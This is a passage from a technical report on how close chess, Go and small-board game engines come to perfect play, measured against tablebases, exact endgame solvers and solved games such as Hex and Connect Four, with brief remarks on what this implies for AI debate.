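The percentages follow from the counts. Haque and colleagues also report separate error rates for wins and draws, but some of the rates for a pawn against a queen or rook don't match their own counts.

Training greatly reduced mistakes. The weak network made mistakes in 10 percent of the four-piece positions without search. With 1,600 simulations, it still made 79,991 mistakes, more than the strong network made without search.

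Even 1,600 simulations is a small search, which would take a fiftieth of a second at AlphaZero's speed, so a tournament engine would presumably make fewer mistakes than the table shows. But the table's figures are averages over all positions, and an opponent who could find the 89 failures could exploit them even though they are rare.

Mistakes are also unevenly spread within an ending. Queen against rook is normally a win for the queen, and only 3.4 percent of its positions are draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2 percent of the draws but only 0.15 percent of the wins. With 400 simulations, the rates fell to 0.029 and 0.0014 percent, so mistakes were still more common in draws than in wins, by a factor of about twenty.

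Decision depth explains less than one might expect. The network without search erred most often at depths that few positions share, even when those depths were shallow. It may have had less practice with such positions, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often each depth came up in the training games. In queen against rook, searching with 400 simulations removed every mistake at shallow depths. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a 2024 talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, put the cut-off at 35 plies. But the thesis reports that a few shallow mistakes survived 400 simulations in both queen against queen and pawn against queen.

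### How search corrects a move, or spoils it

At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the value network's estimates for the positions examined so far after that move. U is a bonus for exploration:

U = C · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and C is a factor that grows slowly. The bonus for a move shrinks as the search tries it more, so Q dominates in a long search. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it tried most often. The policy network therefore has the most influence at the start, and the value network determines the outcome later.

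Search usually helps. In one queen ending, the policy network gave a drawing move a slightly higher probability (0.107) than the winning move (0.097). But the value network gave the winning move 0.35 and the drawing move 0.01, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search settled on the winning move after a few simulations.

It works badly when the value network is wrong as well. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from becoming a queen. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5. Moving it to c3 only draws, because of a trap:

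1. Black moves the rook to b6, threatening to go to c6 and win the pawn.
2. White promotes the pawn to a queen on c8.
3. Black moves the rook to c6, attacking both the king and the new queen.
4. White has to take the rook with the queen. Black's king is then not in check but has no legal move, which is stalemate, a draw.

With White's king on d3, the trap fails, since Black's king could escape to b4.

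Both networks favoured the drawing move:

| King move | Result | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | draw | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| d3 | win | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| d5 | win | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The search explored all three moves but returned most often to c3, which had the highest average value for about 6,000 simulations. One good reply by Black can spoil the win, but because Q is an average, the search had to examine that reply many times before the estimate for c3 fell. After about 6,000 simulations, the move to d3 had the better average but had still been tried fewer times than c3. The engine chose a winning move after about 12,000 simulations.

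This position has a decision depth of 59 plies, but the trap plays out in five. Most of the 59 plies are the slow queen-against-rook win that follows the correct move. Decision depth measures how long the game would last, which may have little to do with how far ahead a player must look to choose correctly.

Search can also replace a correct move with a mistake. In one pawn ending, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2 against a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares. Both sides then promote, and White checks the black king until it stands in line with Black's new queen, which White captures. The policy network narrowly ranked the pawn move first, but the value network's estimate showed little advantage in it, and in every search of up to 1,600 simulations the engine chose a king move that only draws. At about 2,200 simulations, the search reached the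 positions in which Black loses the queen, and the estimate for the pawn move rose sharply. The engine played the pawn move from 2,700 simulations on.

The longest such lapse in the thesis comes from an ending of queen and rook against queen. The engine chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, then switched to drawing moves. It did not return to a winning move until it had run 80,187 simulations, which take about one second at AlphaZero's speed.

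Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy network was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. Seventeen of these positions are pawn against pawn, and the 19 together make up about a fifth of the 89 mistakes left at 1,600 simulations.

### A harder ending and a second engine

To see whether the results hold with more pieces, Haque tested a random 1 percent of positions from the queen and rook against queen endgame. After removing positions where the choice of move could not matter, 683,022 won positions and 147,694 drawn positions remained.

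| Search | Mistakes in won positions | Mistakes in drawn positions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14% | 5.19% | 1.86% |
| 400 simulations | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 simulations | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 simulations | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

At 1,600 simulations the engine erred about 65 times as often as it did with four pieces. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of adding a piece, because Haque compared one ending, chosen partly for its long and difficult wins, with the average of six others. Drawn positions were again much harder than won ones, and the gap grew to nearly a factor of ten by 1,600 simulations.

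The longest win in this ending takes 131 plies. Leela found the right first move with or without search, and both its policy network and its value network favoured a winning move. The first move of a long win can therefore be easy to choose. But Haque tested only single moves, so it is unclear whether Leela would have won before the fifty-move rule ended the game.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the two engines. Stockfish now combines its conventional search with a neural network that is much smaller than Leela's and designed to run fast on an ordinary processor. Testing both engines shows whether the mistakes are specific to AlphaZero's design.

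Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, while Leela erred in 1.32 and 1.07 percent, respectively. These rates combine complete sets of three- and four-piece positions with a 1 percent sample of five-piece positions. Stockfish made fewer mistakes with three pieces and in most five-piece endings, while Leela made fewer in most four-piece endings.

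Stockfish and Leela tended to struggle with the same endings. Both had their highest error rate in drawn positions of queen against rook, where Stockfish went wrong 9.6 percent of the time and Leela 4.6 percent. Both also found bishop and knight against pawn difficult. Sadmine and colleagues then let each engine search 400 positions in four of the comparisons with the largest differences. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed.

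The study provides little evidence about either engine at full strength. Stockfish depends on search more than Leela does, so a test without search leaves out most of what makes Stockfish strong. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option allowed. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates Stockfish at 2838 when limited to 3,000 positions per move. According to Haque's thesis, Stockfish's lower skill levels work by sometimes choosing a weaker move. If the rating option works the same way, it caused some of Stockfish's mistakes.

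Leela also did far worse than in the earlier study. Without search, it made 9,150 mistakes in about 2.7 million rook-against-rook positions, compared with 252 in 2.4 million for the strong network that Haque and colleagues used. The later study used newer software, so the difference is probably due to a weaker network or the rating limit.

### What predicts human mistakes

Anderson and colleagues used tablebases to study human play. They collected positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million online games, mostly between amateurs, and about a million tournament games between top players. After excluding lost positions, they had 24.6 million moves from the online games and 880,000 from the tournaments.

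The researchers' simplest measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are mistakes. If nine of a player's ten legal moves worsen the result, the blunder potential is 0.9. They then trained a program to predict whether an online player had made a mistake. Half the examples were mistakes, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
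|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Once the program was given the difficulty of the position, adding the players' ratings and the time on the clock did not improve its predictions. Anderson and colleagues also removed differences in difficulty by comparing players who faced the same position, for each of 25 common positions. Predictions based on ratings were then 62 percent correct, and those based on time were 54 percent correct.

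Skill still matters a lot. A simple model fits the data fairly well: a player is c times as likely to choose any given correct move as any given mistake. With blunder potential β, the chance of a mistake is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players. With these values, the formula gives a tournament player in a dangerous position (β = 0.9) an 8.3 percent chance of a mistake, compared with 2.8 percent for an online player in a safer position (β = 0.3).

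An engine's training corresponds roughly to a human player's skill, and its search to thinking time. In the Alberta experiments, training cut Leela's mistakes in four-piece endings by a factor of 43, and searching with 400 simulations cut them by a further factor of 67. But the mistakes a given engine still makes depend on the difficulty of the position, as people's do.

Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions in which higher-rated players made more mistakes than lower-rated ones. They could not explain this as a deliberate gamble, because the player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. Similarly, more search usually improves Leela's choice but makes it worse in some positions.

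### Positions too large for a tablebase

Most of a chess game is played with more than seven pieces on the board, and tablebases don't cover those positions. People can still prove the result in some of them by reasoning. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected positions of this kind that were known to confuse engines and tested AlphaZero on them.

Many of these positions are fortresses, in which the weaker side cannot be beaten however much material the other side has. In a famous example proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's four pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares.

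Search is poorly suited to this kind of position because neither side can make progress. No short line of play ends in a result, and the fifty-move rule leads to a draw only after a hundred plies. Until then, the search depends on a value network that has learned that a queen and two rooks normally win.

Zahavy and colleagues tested a version of AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and related positions, where it had to estimate the result, and on a "Challenge" set of 15 puzzles, where it had to find a sequence of moves. With a shortened training run and a million simulations per position, it solved 3.6 percent of the first set and 11.8 percent of the second. When they trained it again, starting half of its self-play games from these positions without giving it the solutions, its scores rose to 96 and 76 percent. The network could represent the right answers, but ordinary self-play had never led it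 to positions where it would learn them.

The new skill did not carry over to unfamiliar types of position. When Zahavy and colleagues split the 53 positions at random and trained AlphaZero on 36 of them, it solved 88 percent of the other 17. When they instead held out Penrose's position and all its variations, it solved only 12 percent of those. Choosing moves more randomly during training raised the score on the Challenge puzzles. Starting some games with the fifty-move count already well advanced, so that the draw was close enough for the engine to reach, raised the score on the fortresses to 100 percent.

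Full training and far more search also helped, but much less. A fully trained AlphaZero with 100 million simulations per position solved 45 percent of the fortress set and 30 percent of the Challenge set. Stockfish 15, with 20 minutes per move, solved 57 and 51 percent, respectively.

These scores don't measure how often such failures occur in games, because people selected the positions for having defeated engines. The fortress set also tests how an engine judges a position rather than which move it chooses. In one of its positions, White has two legal moves and both draw, so an engine that wrongly expects to win cannot make a mistake there. The misjudgement could affect the result only earlier in the game, if it led the engine to enter the fortress when a real win was available.

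Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten players within one network and rewarded nine of them for playing differently from the others. The team solved 53 percent of the Challenge puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any player solved it, while ordinary AlphaZero solved 30 percent. So some blind spots come from a particular training run rather than the method. But someone still has to choose the right player for each puzzle, and the best selection rule they reported for this set solved only 42 percent.

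### Newer engines

All of these engines are now several years old. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692, against an estimated 2747 for the original Stockfish. Leela now uses a transformer, the design behind large language models, instead of the type of network that Haque tested. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the newer network BT4 plays at grandmaster level using its policy network alone. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a related network recognises a fortress as drawn and finds the only move that holds it.

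Nobody seems to have repeated the tablebase tests on these engines. They would probably make fewer mistakes, but newer results on chess puzzles suggest that search still corrects most of what the network gets wrong. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a version of Leela solved 88.6 percent of a set of puzzles with its policy network alone and 99.6 percent with 400 search simulations.

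Playing strength is also a poor guide to accuracy in hard positions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) compares several ways of training a network that plays without search. One method raised the network's score on the hardest puzzles from 60 to 68 percent, but the resulting player was 258 rating points weaker than the original and scored only about one point in five against it.

Mistakes are most likely to persist in positions where the result differs from the usual one for those pieces, such as a draw with queen against rook or a fortress against overwhelming material. A short search corrects the network's evaluation if it is wrong only for the current position, but more search helps slowly or not at all if the evaluation is wrong in the same way for nearly every position that follows.

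A weaker player can sometimes steer a game into such positions. Zahavy and colleagues write that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in 2008 by blocking the position and offering sacrifices until it tried too hard to win. They add that such successes have become rarer as engines have improved.

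## Go engines measured against an exact solver

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, plays far better than any person, but it chose a losing move about a quarter of the time on 22 endgame problems that another program can solve exactly. Giving it a thousand times more search did not steadily improve its results.

It was already clear from self-play games that Go engines make mistakes. White receives a fixed number of points, called komi, as compensation for moving second, and komi usually includes a half point to prevent draws. With perfect play on both sides, the same colour would then win every game. Haque and colleagues point out that Black and White each win some self-play games, so some of those games must contain mistakes. Identifying the mistaken moves requires knowing the true value of each position.

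### Why Go has no tablebases

Programmers can build chess tablebases starting with the positions that have the fewest pieces, because captures remove pieces permanently. In Go, players add stones, and a capture reopens the points where the captured stones stood. The number of possible late positions on the full 19 × 19 board is still enormous, so no small collection of endings covers them.

Researchers have solved Go completely on very small boards. The largest boards solved in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) have 30 points, while the full board has 361. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, and Kharma and Schintke estimate that a 6 × 6 board would take their 192-thread machine at least 50 days. Exact values also depend on details of the rules. On a 4 × 7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the simplified repetition rule that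 earlier solvers used, but wins by only 12 when the rules forbid any earlier position from recurring.

Programs can also solve some local fights on a full-sized board. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested solvers on problems in which one side must save a group of stones from capture. Their better solver solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known dictionary within five minutes each. In two of the seven problems they examined closely, the solvers found a saving move that the dictionary does not accept as an answer. In one of those two, the neural network guiding the search misjudged the first two moves of both solutions. That result is only weak evidence about KataGo, because the network was small and trained for this task. The best evidence about KataGo comes from the endgame, where a different method gives exact answers.

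### Solving an endgame region by region

Late in a game, stones that nobody can capture often divide the board into separate regions, and a move in one region has no effect on the others. A search of the whole board doesn't benefit from this separation, because it has to cover every order in which the players might move between regions. *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (Müller and Gasser, 1996) described a program that analyses each region separately and then combines the results.

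A region has no single score until play in it is finished. Players alternate turns on the whole board, but one may move twice in a row in a region while the other plays elsewhere. The program therefore gives each region a combinatorial game value, written {B | W}, where B is the region's value if Black moves there first and W is its value if White does. Points for Black are positive and points for White are negative.

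Take a position with two unfinished regions and White to move:

- In region A, worth {0 | −2}, White can capture a black stone. This gains two points, one for the stone and one for the point it stood on. If Black moves first, the stone is safe and nobody scores.
- Region B, worth {3 | {2 | 0}}, is a corridor of Black's territory with one open end. Black can close it and keep three points. If White enters, Black can still close it for two points, but a second white move leaves Black with nothing.

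Both values occur in an endgame that Müller and Gasser analyse. Suppose White leads by half a point on the rest of the board, including komi.

| White's first move | Best play from there | Region A | Region B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| captures the stone | Black closes the corridor | −2 | 3 | Black wins by ½ |
| enters the corridor | Black closes it, White captures the stone | −2 | 2 | White wins by ½ |
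| enters the corridor | Black saves the stone, White moves in further | 0 | 0 | White wins by ½ |

White does better to enter the corridor first, although the capture looks larger because it gains two points at once, while entering takes only one point from Black if Black replies there. After White enters, each region is worth two points to whoever plays there next, and each player gets one region. If White captures first, Black closes the corridor and no contested points are left for White.

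Average values do not help White choose between the two moves. If {2 | 0} counts as one point, region A is worth −1 on average and region B is worth 2, so either move improves White's position by exactly one point. The better move wins because of who gets the last contested points.

Müller (2000), in *Decomposition Search*, presents the method that the solver uses:

1. Identify the stones and territory that are safe however the game continues.
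2. Divide the remaining points into regions.
3. Search each region, allowing either player to make several moves in a row.
4. Score the finished positions and work backwards to find the region's combinatorial game value.
5. Compare the possible moves by their incentives, and play the best one.

A move's incentive is how much it improves its region for the player who makes it. Incentives are combinatorial game values, and some pairs of these cannot be ranked. If one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others, the solver plays that move without searching. Otherwise it searches the leading candidates. In the example, the move into the corridor has the better incentive, so the solver would choose it at once.

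This greatly reduces the number of positions to search. For one endgame with six regions and 20 open points, Müller's solver examined 48 positions, while alpha-beta, the standard method for searching the whole board, examined 463,941,123. The solver also found perfect play for a full-sized board with 29 regions in 1.1 seconds, although the solution is 62 moves long.

Some endgames stay hard even after the board is split into separate regions. David Wolfe, a mathematician who works on Go endgames, notes a proof by Morris that playing a sum of small local games perfectly is PSPACE-complete. The solver is fast because one move's incentive often beats all the others. It needs completely safe borders and regions almost free of ko.

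### KataGo's mistakes

Wolfe and Elwyn Berlekamp developed much of this theory in the book *Mathematical Go*, which also contains 22 endgame problems where White moves first and can win by half a point. Husna recounts in *Analyzing KataGo* (2024) that Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from a prepared endgame, then swapped colours and won again.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the engine on these problems and on three sets derived from them. The modified problems have the same local values but clearer borders, so that the solver can prove the regions independent. The "perfect games" are positions that arose when the solver played out nine of the modified problems. Husna and Müller made the last set by turning some of the 29 regions in problem C.11 into settled territory.

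KataGo learned from self-play, as AlphaZero did, but its network also predicts the final score and who will own each point. Husna and Müller compared a small, weak network with a much larger one that was among the strongest available. Each network chose moves both without search and with 100 visits. A visit is one step of the search, like a simulation in the chess studies. A move was correct if it kept the score that perfect play would give. This test is stricter than the tablebase test, because a player who is losing can still make a mistake by losing an extra point. The rates are averages over five runs.

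| Positions | Number | Weak network | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Positions from C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Most of the original and modified problems have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the other two sets often have four to ten. The perfect games also get easier as the solver plays them out, because fewer contested points remain.

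Some of KataGo's misjudgements go unnoticed when a position has several correct moves. Husna and Müller looked separately at positions where one incentive beats all the others. In the C.11 positions of this kind, the strong network with 100 visits always kept the score, but it chose a move with the best incentive only 73.8 percent of the time. In the perfect games, it kept the score 97.6 percent of the time and chose a move with the best incentive 85 percent of the time. KataGo often plays a slightly inferior move that is still good enough, but such a move loses in a problem with only one winning move.

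Many of KataGo's errors resemble the one in the worked example. Husna and Müller report that it has trouble with long corridors of similar value and often takes a simple capture when another move is worth slightly more. In the modified version of problem C.4, the strong network without search gave a losing move a probability 34 percentage points higher than it gave the only winning move. Haque and colleagues attribute this to the network's tendency to overrate captures.

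### When more search stops helping

Husna and Müller then doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60 percent of the original and modified problems. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall.

The fall may not be real, because with 22 problems one extra mistake changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports a variation of 20 to 30 percent between runs. Husna and Müller conclude that larger searches generally helped. The stronger finding is that several problems remained unsolved even with about a thousand times more search. Husna and Müller suggest that in some of these positions KataGo picks a correct move largely by chance.

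Problem C.3 shows how this happens. White's only winning move is at K1 (Go players name points by column and row, as in chess). The strong network gives K1 a probability of about 10 percent and gives three losing moves 35, 17 and 11 percent. The search initially favours one of these, J13, but its estimated value drops as the search continues. K1 rises for a while, then falls back. F11, another losing move, starts with a low probability and gradually becomes the engine's choice. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further search goes to F11. Husna and Müller extended the search beyond 200,000 visits, and KataGo never chose K1.

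A perfect evaluation would give White a 100 percent chance of winning after K1 and no chance after the other moves. KataGo's estimates were all between about 30 and 34 percent. The search concentrates on moves with high estimates, so when the estimates are nearly the same, small errors determine which move it searches most.

C.11 has the opposite problem. In its modified version, four moves win, but KataGo rates the winning moves and several losing ones as good for White. At about 1,600 visits it chooses P9, a winning move, but with more search its estimate for P9 falls again and it switches to C5, which loses.

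For KataGo's strong network, 100 visits cut the average number of mistakes on the 22 original problems from 9.2 to 5.8. In the chess experiments, 400 simulations cut Leela's mistakes in four-piece positions by a factor of 67. The Go test is harder, because Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their problems to be difficult, while the chess researchers tested every relevant position. The chess fortresses that Zahavy and colleagues collected are a fairer comparison. AlphaZero was wrong on those more than half the time, even with 100 million simulations.

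The explanation is probably the same as for the fortresses. In C.3, the difference between K1 and F11 is probably a single point that one player gains near the end, after many moves in other regions. The search cannot follow most lines that far, so it relies on the network's estimates of unfinished positions. Those positions contain the same corridors that the network misjudged at the start. Husna and Müller did not test this explanation, and they say their experiments were not detailed enough to show why KataGo has trouble identifying the best incentives.

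### From errors per move to lost games

Husna and Müller also had KataGo play the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions, all of them won for White. Playing White, the solver won all 120 matches, while KataGo won 109, or 90.8 percent. KataGo also won all 333 matches that began from C.11 positions.

The sources differ on how much KataGo searched in these matches. Husna and Müller's paper gives 500 visits, but Husna's thesis and the slides by Haque and colleagues give 100. All three report the same success rate, so they almost certainly describe the same matches. The text of the thesis also mentions 500 visits for a different experiment whose graphs are labelled 100. The paper's figure of 500 is therefore probably a mistake, and the matches probably used 100 visits.

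With that much search, KataGo chose correctly in 98.3 percent of the perfect-game positions, yet it lost 9.2 percent of the matches. White has to choose correctly at every turn, because a half-point lead does not survive even one lost point. If the chance of a mistake is 1.7 percent on every move and mistakes are independent, the chance of still winning after n moves is 0.983ⁿ:

| Moves White has to make | Chance of keeping the win |
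|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 31 | 59% |

The 126 positions came from only nine games, so most matches were short, and a loss rate near 9 percent is roughly what this model predicts. The last row corresponds to White's share of a 62-move solution like that of C.11. It shows how errors add up but does not predict KataGo's results there, since KataGo's error rate in the C.11 positions was much lower. Many of the matches started from different points in the same game, so one position that KataGo misjudges could account for several of the 11 losses. For a debater defending a true answer, the risk of losing would add up in the same way whenever one wrong statement can lose the debate.

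### How far the results extend

These puzzles are simpler than real endgames. Müller notes that their regions are fully independent, their territories are completely safe, and they contain almost no ko, but he argues that the local positions and their values are realistic. The puzzles are also set up so that half a point decides the game. To exploit these mistakes, a player would have to stay within about a point of KataGo until the endgame, and attackers have found easier ways to beat it.

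Researchers who study ordinary Go games usually have no exact solver, so they measure mistakes against KataGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) scores each move by how many points it loses compared with KataGo's choice after 1,000 visits. The paper notes that this measure may favour engines built like KataGo. The measure also can't detect KataGo's blind spots, so in problem C.3, a player who found K1 would probably appear to have made a mistake.

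The network that Husna and Müller tested is now old. According to KataGo's news page, the first official network of its type came out in March 2023, and larger, stronger ones followed in May 2024 and April 2026. In July 2026, KataGo released its first transformer networks and described them as stronger than all earlier models. No published study seems to have tested any of these newer networks against the solver. They probably solve more of the 22 problems, but extra search helped the older network so little that higher playing strength alone is weak evidence that they solve nearly all of them.

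Small boards offer some indirect evidence. *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo*, an informal comparison with a perfect 5 × 5 game, found that one KataGo network usually agreed with the perfect move but several times ranked it second, sometimes only because two moves were equivalent. The KataGo project also publishes opening books, large collections of analysed positions, and describes those for 7 × 7 as "possibly approaching optimal" (KataGo, 2023). The 9 × 9 books are less certain. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), a revision that made them about 70 percent larger left most of the lines considered drawn unchanged, but the evaluations of some other variations changed substantially.

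## Training from scratch in games with known solutions

Self-play can produce agents that come very close to perfect play in a small game, but the amount of training needed varies enormously between games. On Hex boards up to 9 × 9, agents that learned by self-play matched a perfect program. Shorter training runs in Connect Four and on rectangular Chomp boards produced agents that could give up a forced win on the first move. In Nim, where a short calculation finds the winning move, self-play made almost no progress once there were seven heaps.

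The chess and Go tests covered only endings and composed problems. The games in this section are small enough for a program to judge every move from first to last. Training new agents to play them also takes little compute, so researchers can see how accuracy changes with training.

### What it means to solve a game

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position but no one knows a strategy that achieves it, as with Hex on large boards. It is weakly solved when a practical program can achieve that result from the starting position against any opponent. It is strongly solved when the result of perfect play is known for every position.

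Takizawa weakly solved Othello and found that perfect play leads to a draw, as expert players had predicted. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, and the proof required examining only a small fraction of them. The resulting program never loses a game played from the starting position, but the solution does not give the value of every position that a trained player might reach.

Connect Four is strongly solved. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes an 89.6-gigabyte table, computed in 47 hours, that covers every position. The first player wins by starting in the centre column, but the best defence delays the win until the 41st of 42 possible discs.

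In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) similarly distinguish champions from experts. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering the game into positions it knows. An expert finds the correct move in every legal position. The guarantees about debate require low exploitability, so a champion would be enough for any one question. But each new question is a new starting position, and a debater that is a champion from nearly all of them is close to being an expert.

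### Hex: close to perfect, at a predictable cost

The best evidence that self-play can approach perfect play comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 agents on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Their networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training, had them play each other, and gave them Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another.

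Ratings normally measure only relative strength. Jones could anchor them to perfect play because a conventional program called MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero and had the top agents play 128 games against it. They matched its rating on every board size.

The first player can always win at Hex, and the agents moved first in half of the games. MoHex never loses when it moves first, so to draw level with it, an agent must win essentially every game in which the agent moves first. Each agent played only 64 such games, so even one that won them all might lose as many as one in twenty over a longer match.

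Jones also reports that training an agent to nearly perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took about three hours on one graphics card. "Nearly perfect" here means a rating of −50, at which a player should score about 43 percent against a perfect opponent. It could win only when moving first, so it would lose about one in seven of the games it should win. That is excellent play by most standards, but the player's exploitability from the starting position is at least 0.14.

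The matches are also a mild test when the agent moves first. MoHex then starts from a lost position, where every move loses against perfect play, so even a perfect player need not choose the moves that are hardest to answer. An opponent looking for the agent's weaknesses might do better than MoHex.

Jones then measured how the best rating depends on the computation used in training. If C is the number of arithmetic operations and n is the length of the board's side, the best rating in the range where agents are still improving is roughly

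510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · n − 4,400

until it reaches zero. Ten times as much computation adds about 500 points. Setting the formula to zero gives the computation needed for perfect play, which grows by a factor of 10 to the power 430/510, or about seven, each time the board gains a row and a column.

A factor of seven is small compared with the growth of the game. Going from an 8 × 8 board to a 9 × 9 board adds 17 cells, which multiplies the number of possible arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty cells by about 129 million. The agents cannot have memorised positions, so they must have learned something about Hex that applies to unseen positions.

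If the trend continued beyond the boards Jones tested, the three-hour training run would take about six days on an 11 × 11 board and about 97,000 years on a 19 × 19 board, using the same graphics card. Developers have far more hardware than that, but if each step in board size multiplies the computation needed by a constant factor, it eventually exceeds any budget. Hex has been proved PSPACE-complete, which also gives reason to expect this growth, although the proof concerns arbitrary positions rather than games from an empty board.

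Performance never made the kind of jump that Jones thought might indicate that an agent had discovered a key idea. Progress was so smooth that results from small boards predicted those on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as Jones included more board sizes. Training and search could also substitute for each other. An agent with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. In the hardest Go endgame problems, by contrast, a thousand times more search often failed to correct KataGo's errors.

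*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. Playing strength in both games grows as a power of the training computation and also of the network's size. These results suggest that longer training would bring Connect Four agents closer to perfection too. But a trend in ratings only shows how fast agents improve. Researchers need a perfect player for comparison to measure how far the agents are from perfect play.

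### Connect Four: how strict is the test?

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid with seven columns and six rows. The first to line up four discs wins, and the game is a draw if the grid fills up. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-type agents on this game with three random seeds and compared their moves with a perfect solver.

In 60 games of self-play, the agents chose the same move as the solver 78.5 percent of the time, but they never matched it for a whole game. The first mismatch came after 0.9 moves on average. On 56 positions reached by random moves, the agents matched the solver only 58.9 percent of the time.

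These figures overstate the number of mistakes, as this report defines them, because the solver's scores depend on how quickly a player wins or loses. If there are m discs on the board and the player to move can win at once, the solver gives that move a score of (43 − m)/2, rounded down, so earlier wins score higher. A draw scores zero, and a loss scores the negative of the opponent's winning score. Kong and colleagues count a move as correct only if it has the highest available score, so winning more slowly or losing sooner than necessary counts as an error. The tablebase studies of chess engines counted neither as an error. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), which uses the same solver, calls it a "strong" oracle because it gives the distance to the end of the game as well as the result.

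Kong and colleagues print one game in full, so readers can separate the two kinds of error. Eight of its 39 moves differ from the solver's choice. Both scores in the table are from the point of view of the player making the move.

| Move | Player | Best score available | Score of the move played | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1 | −1 | win becomes loss |
| 3 | first | −1 | −2 | faster loss |
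| 4 | second | 2 | 1 | slower win |
| 9 | first | −1 | −3 | faster loss |
| 10 | second | 3 | 0 | win becomes draw |
| 11 | first | 0 | −2 | draw becomes loss |
| 14 | second | 2 | 0 | win becomes draw |
| 22 | second | 0 | −2 | draw becomes loss |

Three of the eight errors affect only how quickly the game reaches its result. Counting only the other five as mistakes raises the share of correct moves in this game from 79 to 87 percent. If the game is typical, the same correction would raise the overall figure of 78.5 percent by several points, but the agents would still be far from perfect.

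The finding that none of the 60 games was free of error also depends partly on the strict measure. If both sides play perfectly, the first player wins with its last disc, which gives a score of 1, the lowest possible for a win. Any first move other than the best one must therefore score zero or less and give up the win. The first mismatch came after fewer than 0.9 moves on average, so at least eight of the 60 games must have begun with a real mistake. However, if the second player is the first to depart from the solver, it was already losing and only loses faster. The published figures do not show how many games contained no real mistakes.

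In the printed game, the first player made a losing move at the start but still won because the second player made three mistakes. Kong and colleagues counted 814 cases in which the player to move was in a lost position. That player went on to win in 117 of them, or 14 percent. Training on such a game moves the network's estimate towards the actual result, and so towards treating a lost position as won. The same could happen in debate training when the wrong side wins because its opponent missed the right reply.

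These agents trained on only 14,000 games (20 rounds of 700), or about half a million positions if those games were as long as the average test game. By comparison, Jones allowed up to two billion training samples for 9 × 9 Hex. The agents' training errors had largely levelled off, which suggests that a slightly longer run would not have fixed the problem, but we can't tell from this study what a run a thousand times longer would have done.

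### Chomp: one extra column

Chomp begins with a rectangular grid of squares. On each turn, a player removes a square and everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

The first player can always win on any board larger than one square. If taking only the bottom-right corner were a losing move, the opponent would have a winning reply. But that reply also removes the corner, so the first player could have opened with it and won. As in Hex, this argument proves who wins without identifying the winning move.

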